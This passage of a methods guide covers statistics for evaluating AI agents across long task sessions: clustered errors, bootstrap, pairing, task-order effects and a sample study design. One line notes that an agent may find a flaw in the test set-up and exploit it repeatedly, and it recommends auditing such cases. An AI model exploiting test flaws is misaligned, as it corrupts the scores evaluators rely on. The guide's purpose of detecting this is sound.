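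A company choosing a finished product can rely on a test of that product in its normal harness. For comparing models, Zhang and colleagues describe two options. Researchers can run every model in one fixed harness and limit their conclusions to that harness, or run every model in several harnesses and report how the ranking changes.

### When only the tools grow

The harness can also change while a study is running. Liu and Han cite an estimate that popular harnesses have more than two releases a day, and their own Claude Code runs used several versions. If an update adds tools halfway through a study, any resulting change in the score may look like an effect of history.

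*EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such additions without accumulated history. It divided 802 tasks into sequences of three to six stages. At each stage, the harness gained tools, written procedures called skills, or specialist helper agents, and everything an earlier task needed remained available. A new agent with no memory then attempted both the new tasks and the earlier ones, so any decline on the earlier tasks had to come from the larger harness or from chance.

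The largest average relative losses on earlier tasks were 5.3% after adding tools, 4.0% after adding skills and 34.7% after adding helper agents. The agent with the 34.7% loss solved only 4.2% of all tasks at the end, so its absolute decline was probably about two percentage points. That could be just a few tasks, which makes the 34.7% figure weaker evidence than it seems.

One likely cause is that a coordinating agent changes which helpers it calls. When it failed a task it had solved before, it had often stopped calling helpers that contributed to the earlier success. Calling irrelevant new helpers was a smaller problem.

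Extra tools can improve results. On a set of office tasks, an agent that received only the tools listed as necessary solved 26.0%, while one with the full catalog solved 30.2% but used almost three times as many tokens. Researchers should therefore keep the available tools and helpers fixed during a session study, or give both conditions the same additions at the same points.

### Why tasks in one session are not independent

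Outcomes in the same session tend to be alike because one faulty script can spoil several tasks. Some outcomes would be alike even with resets between tasks, because one session's codebase may be harder than another's.

The design effect gives the resulting increase in the variance of an average score:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of tasks per sequence and r is the correlation between outcomes in the same sequence. Froger and colleagues' 420 coding tasks form 11 sequences, an average of 38.2 tasks each. If r is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 37.2 × 0.05 = 2.86, and the 420 tasks provide as much information as about 420 / 2.86 = 147 independent ones.

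At a 50% score, the usual standard error for 420 tasks is 2.4 percentage points. Multiplying it by √2.86 gives 4.1 points, so the 95% margin of error grows from about ±4.8 to ±8.1 points. The usual standard error is 41% too small in this example. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the errors reported in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

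Making sequences longer adds little information. With 11 sequences and a correlation of 0.05 between scores in the same sequence, the effective number of tasks can't exceed 11 / 0.05 = 220, even if each sequence contains thousands. Dividing the same 420 tasks into 42 sequences of 10 would give about 290 effective tasks. But sequences of 10 can't show what happens after 40 tasks, so researchers studying long sessions need more long sequences.

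The value of 0.05 is an assumption. Researchers can estimate the correlation in a pilot, and should do so separately for each condition because errors that carry over may make it higher in sessions.

### Resampling sequences and pairing conditions

A cluster bootstrap accounts for this grouping without requiring an estimate of r. For 11 sequences, the researcher draws 11 at random, allowing repeats, and keeps every task and run within each. The researcher then averages the scores, repeats the whole process perhaps 10,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the averages as the confidence interval. Drawing individual tasks instead would treat them as independent and usually make the interval too narrow.

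Resampling whole sequences is unreliable when there are very few of them. Froger and colleagues used this method for the session scores on the 160 Search tasks, which form about ten sequences, and resampled individual tasks for the separate scores. Opus's margin of error was ±3.8 points for the separate score and ±6.0 for the session score. DeepSeek's fell from ±4.3 to ±2.4, although grouping shouldn't make a result more certain. The sequences may have had similar averages by chance. Publishing the result for each sequence lets readers see how much a conclusion depends on one or two of them.

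Pairing can make the gap between two conditions much more precise than either score. In this invented example, an agent attempts the same tasks with and without resets:

| Sequence | With resets | Without resets | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 68% | −2 |
| B | 55% | 54% | −1 |
| C | 40% | 37% | −3 |
| D | 35% | 33% | −2 |
| Average | 50% | 48% | −2 |

The standard error of each average score is about 8 points because the sequences vary widely in difficulty. The standard error of the gap between the two conditions is only 0.4 points, because a hard sequence is hard in both. A bootstrap keeps this precision if it resamples sequences and uses both conditions' results for each one drawn.

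Froger and colleagues' coding results show the same benefit. Opus's two scores had margins of ±3.5 and ±3.4 points. Matching the sequences reduced the margin for their difference to ±0.9 points, compared with the √(3.5² + 3.4²), or ±4.9, expected if the scores had been unrelated.

More runs reduce the effect of a lucky or unlucky attempt, but only more sequences reduce the effect of having chosen unusual tasks, so five runs of 11 sequences are not equivalent to 55 different sequences. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of about 4 points for a paired comparison on a programming test with 164 questions, and 1 to 2 points when researchers average over repeated answers.

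Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for grouped and paired results, and *evalci* (2026) is a Python library for this kind of analysis.

### Testing the effect of task order

An agent that keeps its history may do better or worse simply because its tasks arrived in a different order. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) compared methods that let agents learn reusable skills or memories from five episodes. It changed only the order of those episodes, and a different method came first in each of the three orders tested. The method that won in the original order did poorly in the reverse order.

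Task order doesn't always have that large an effect. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) tested a system that speeds up agents by predicting upcoming steps. On one benchmark, its accuracy with memory was 38.0% when similar tasks were grouped and 42.4% when the researchers shuffled them. The best type of memory sometimes depended on the order, but using memory beat using none on every benchmark and in every order. The claim that memory helps can therefore be more robust to task order than a ranking of memory systems.

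Task order can also affect the memory an agent ends up with. *The Past Is Prologue* (2026) shuffled the training tasks, froze the final memory and tested it on the same new problems each time. Scores varied with the order, but they varied less when a filter accepted only some changes to the memory.

*EASE* (2026) uses a design that other researchers can copy. It runs the same 120 tasks in six orders and starts each order with an empty memory. Random orders are fine for unrelated tasks. A small study can also rotate the tasks, for example ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, so that each task appears once in every position. But rotation keeps most neighboring tasks together, so adding a reversed order is useful.

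When some tasks depend on others, researchers can generate random orders and discard those in which one task would block another. In coding tasks taken from a project's history, the code for a later issue often contains the fix for an earlier one, so an agent that sees the later version first may learn the answer. It is safer to reorder only issues whose code versions don't reveal one another's fixes.

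Researchers also need to run the tasks more than once in each order, because scores will vary between runs even when the order is the same. Suppose an agent scores 60% and 64% in one order and 61% and 65% in another. The averages differ by one point while repeated runs differ by four, so there is no sign of an order effect. If the second order gave 50% and 54%, the averages would differ by ten points, and order would be a likely cause.

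Every new order requires running the whole sequence again. *Is One Score Enough?* (2026) mentions this as a reason for using one fixed order in most of its experiments. With a small budget, it is better to test two orders on all sequences than six orders on only one or two.

Plotting success against position in the sequence is useful in any study, provided the plot also shows success on the same tasks after a reset. An agent that finds a flaw in the test set-up early can exploit it again in later tasks, so a sudden rise in success is a reason to audit the results.

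### A specification for a small study

Suppose a team wants to know whether an office agent does worse when it completes ten unrelated tasks in one session. The team could use this plan:

| Part of the study | Specification |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 120 tasks in 12 sequences of 10, each with its own simulated office |
| Reset condition | A new conversation, empty memory and clean files before every task, with the office in its original state |
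| Session condition | Conversation, memory, files and the state of the office all carry over |
| Files-only condition | Files and the state of the office carry over, but the agent starts each task with a new conversation and empty memory |
| Fixed settings | Model version, harness version, tools, context window, compaction rule, and step and token limits per task |
| Runs | Four per task in each condition |
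| Order | Two orders in the session and files-only conditions, with two runs of each |
| Infrastructure failures | Restore the state from just before the task and repeat it, up to twice; report every repeat |
| Main result | Average success in the session condition minus average success in the reset condition |
| Margin of error | Calculated from the 12 paired sequence gaps |

Each condition has 480 attempts, 1,440 in total. Before running the study, the team should check that the tasks remain solvable in both orders. It should also choose the main result in advance so that it can't later emphasize whichever score is most striking. If an attempt still fails for infrastructure reasons after two repeats, the team should calculate the result both with and without that task.

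The files-only condition helps locate the cause of a drop in score. If the agent solves 70% of tasks with resets, 69% with only files and the office state carried over, and 62% in the full session, the conversation or memory is the likely problem. If the files-only score is also 62%, the team should look at the saved files and at damage to the simulated office.

The precision depends mainly on how much the gap varies from one sequence to another. Suppose the standard deviation of the 12 gaps is 8 points. The standard error is then 8 / √12 = 2.3 points, and the 95% margin is about ±5.1 points, using the multiplier of 2.20 for a sample of 12. An average loss of 6 points would be fairly convincing, but a loss of 2 points would be inconclusive, because the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 3. Reporting the 2-point loss as evidence that sessions do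 no harm would be wrong. Reducing the margin to ±3 points would take about 30 sequences.

The team should publish one row of data for every attempt. Each row would give the task, sequence, order, position, run, condition, outcome, tokens used, number of compactions and any infrastructure failure. Other researchers could then recalculate the margins or examine a single sequence. The release should also include the tasks, graders, starting states, harness settings and analysis code.

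Full transcripts are worth publishing too, after removing private information, because scores alone can hide a faulty test. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used software to search transcripts, found that test data had leaked into one harness, and excluded that harness's results.

### Checking someone else's result

These questions can help a reader judge a published session score:

- Did the researchers identify the exact model and harness, and use the same harness for every model they ranked?
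- Did they run the same tasks with resets and with the same limits?
- Did they specify what carried over and how compaction changed it?
- How many separate sequences did they run, and did the margin of error account for the grouping?
- Is the difference larger than the variation between repeated runs?
- Did they try more than one order, or at least limit their claim to the order they tested?
- How many infrastructure failures occurred, and could counting them differently change the conclusion?
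- If they credit memory for a gain, did they compare it with simple controls, such as another user's memory?
- If the test involves predicting when someone needs help, did they report the base rate?
- Could another researcher recalculate the main result from the published data?
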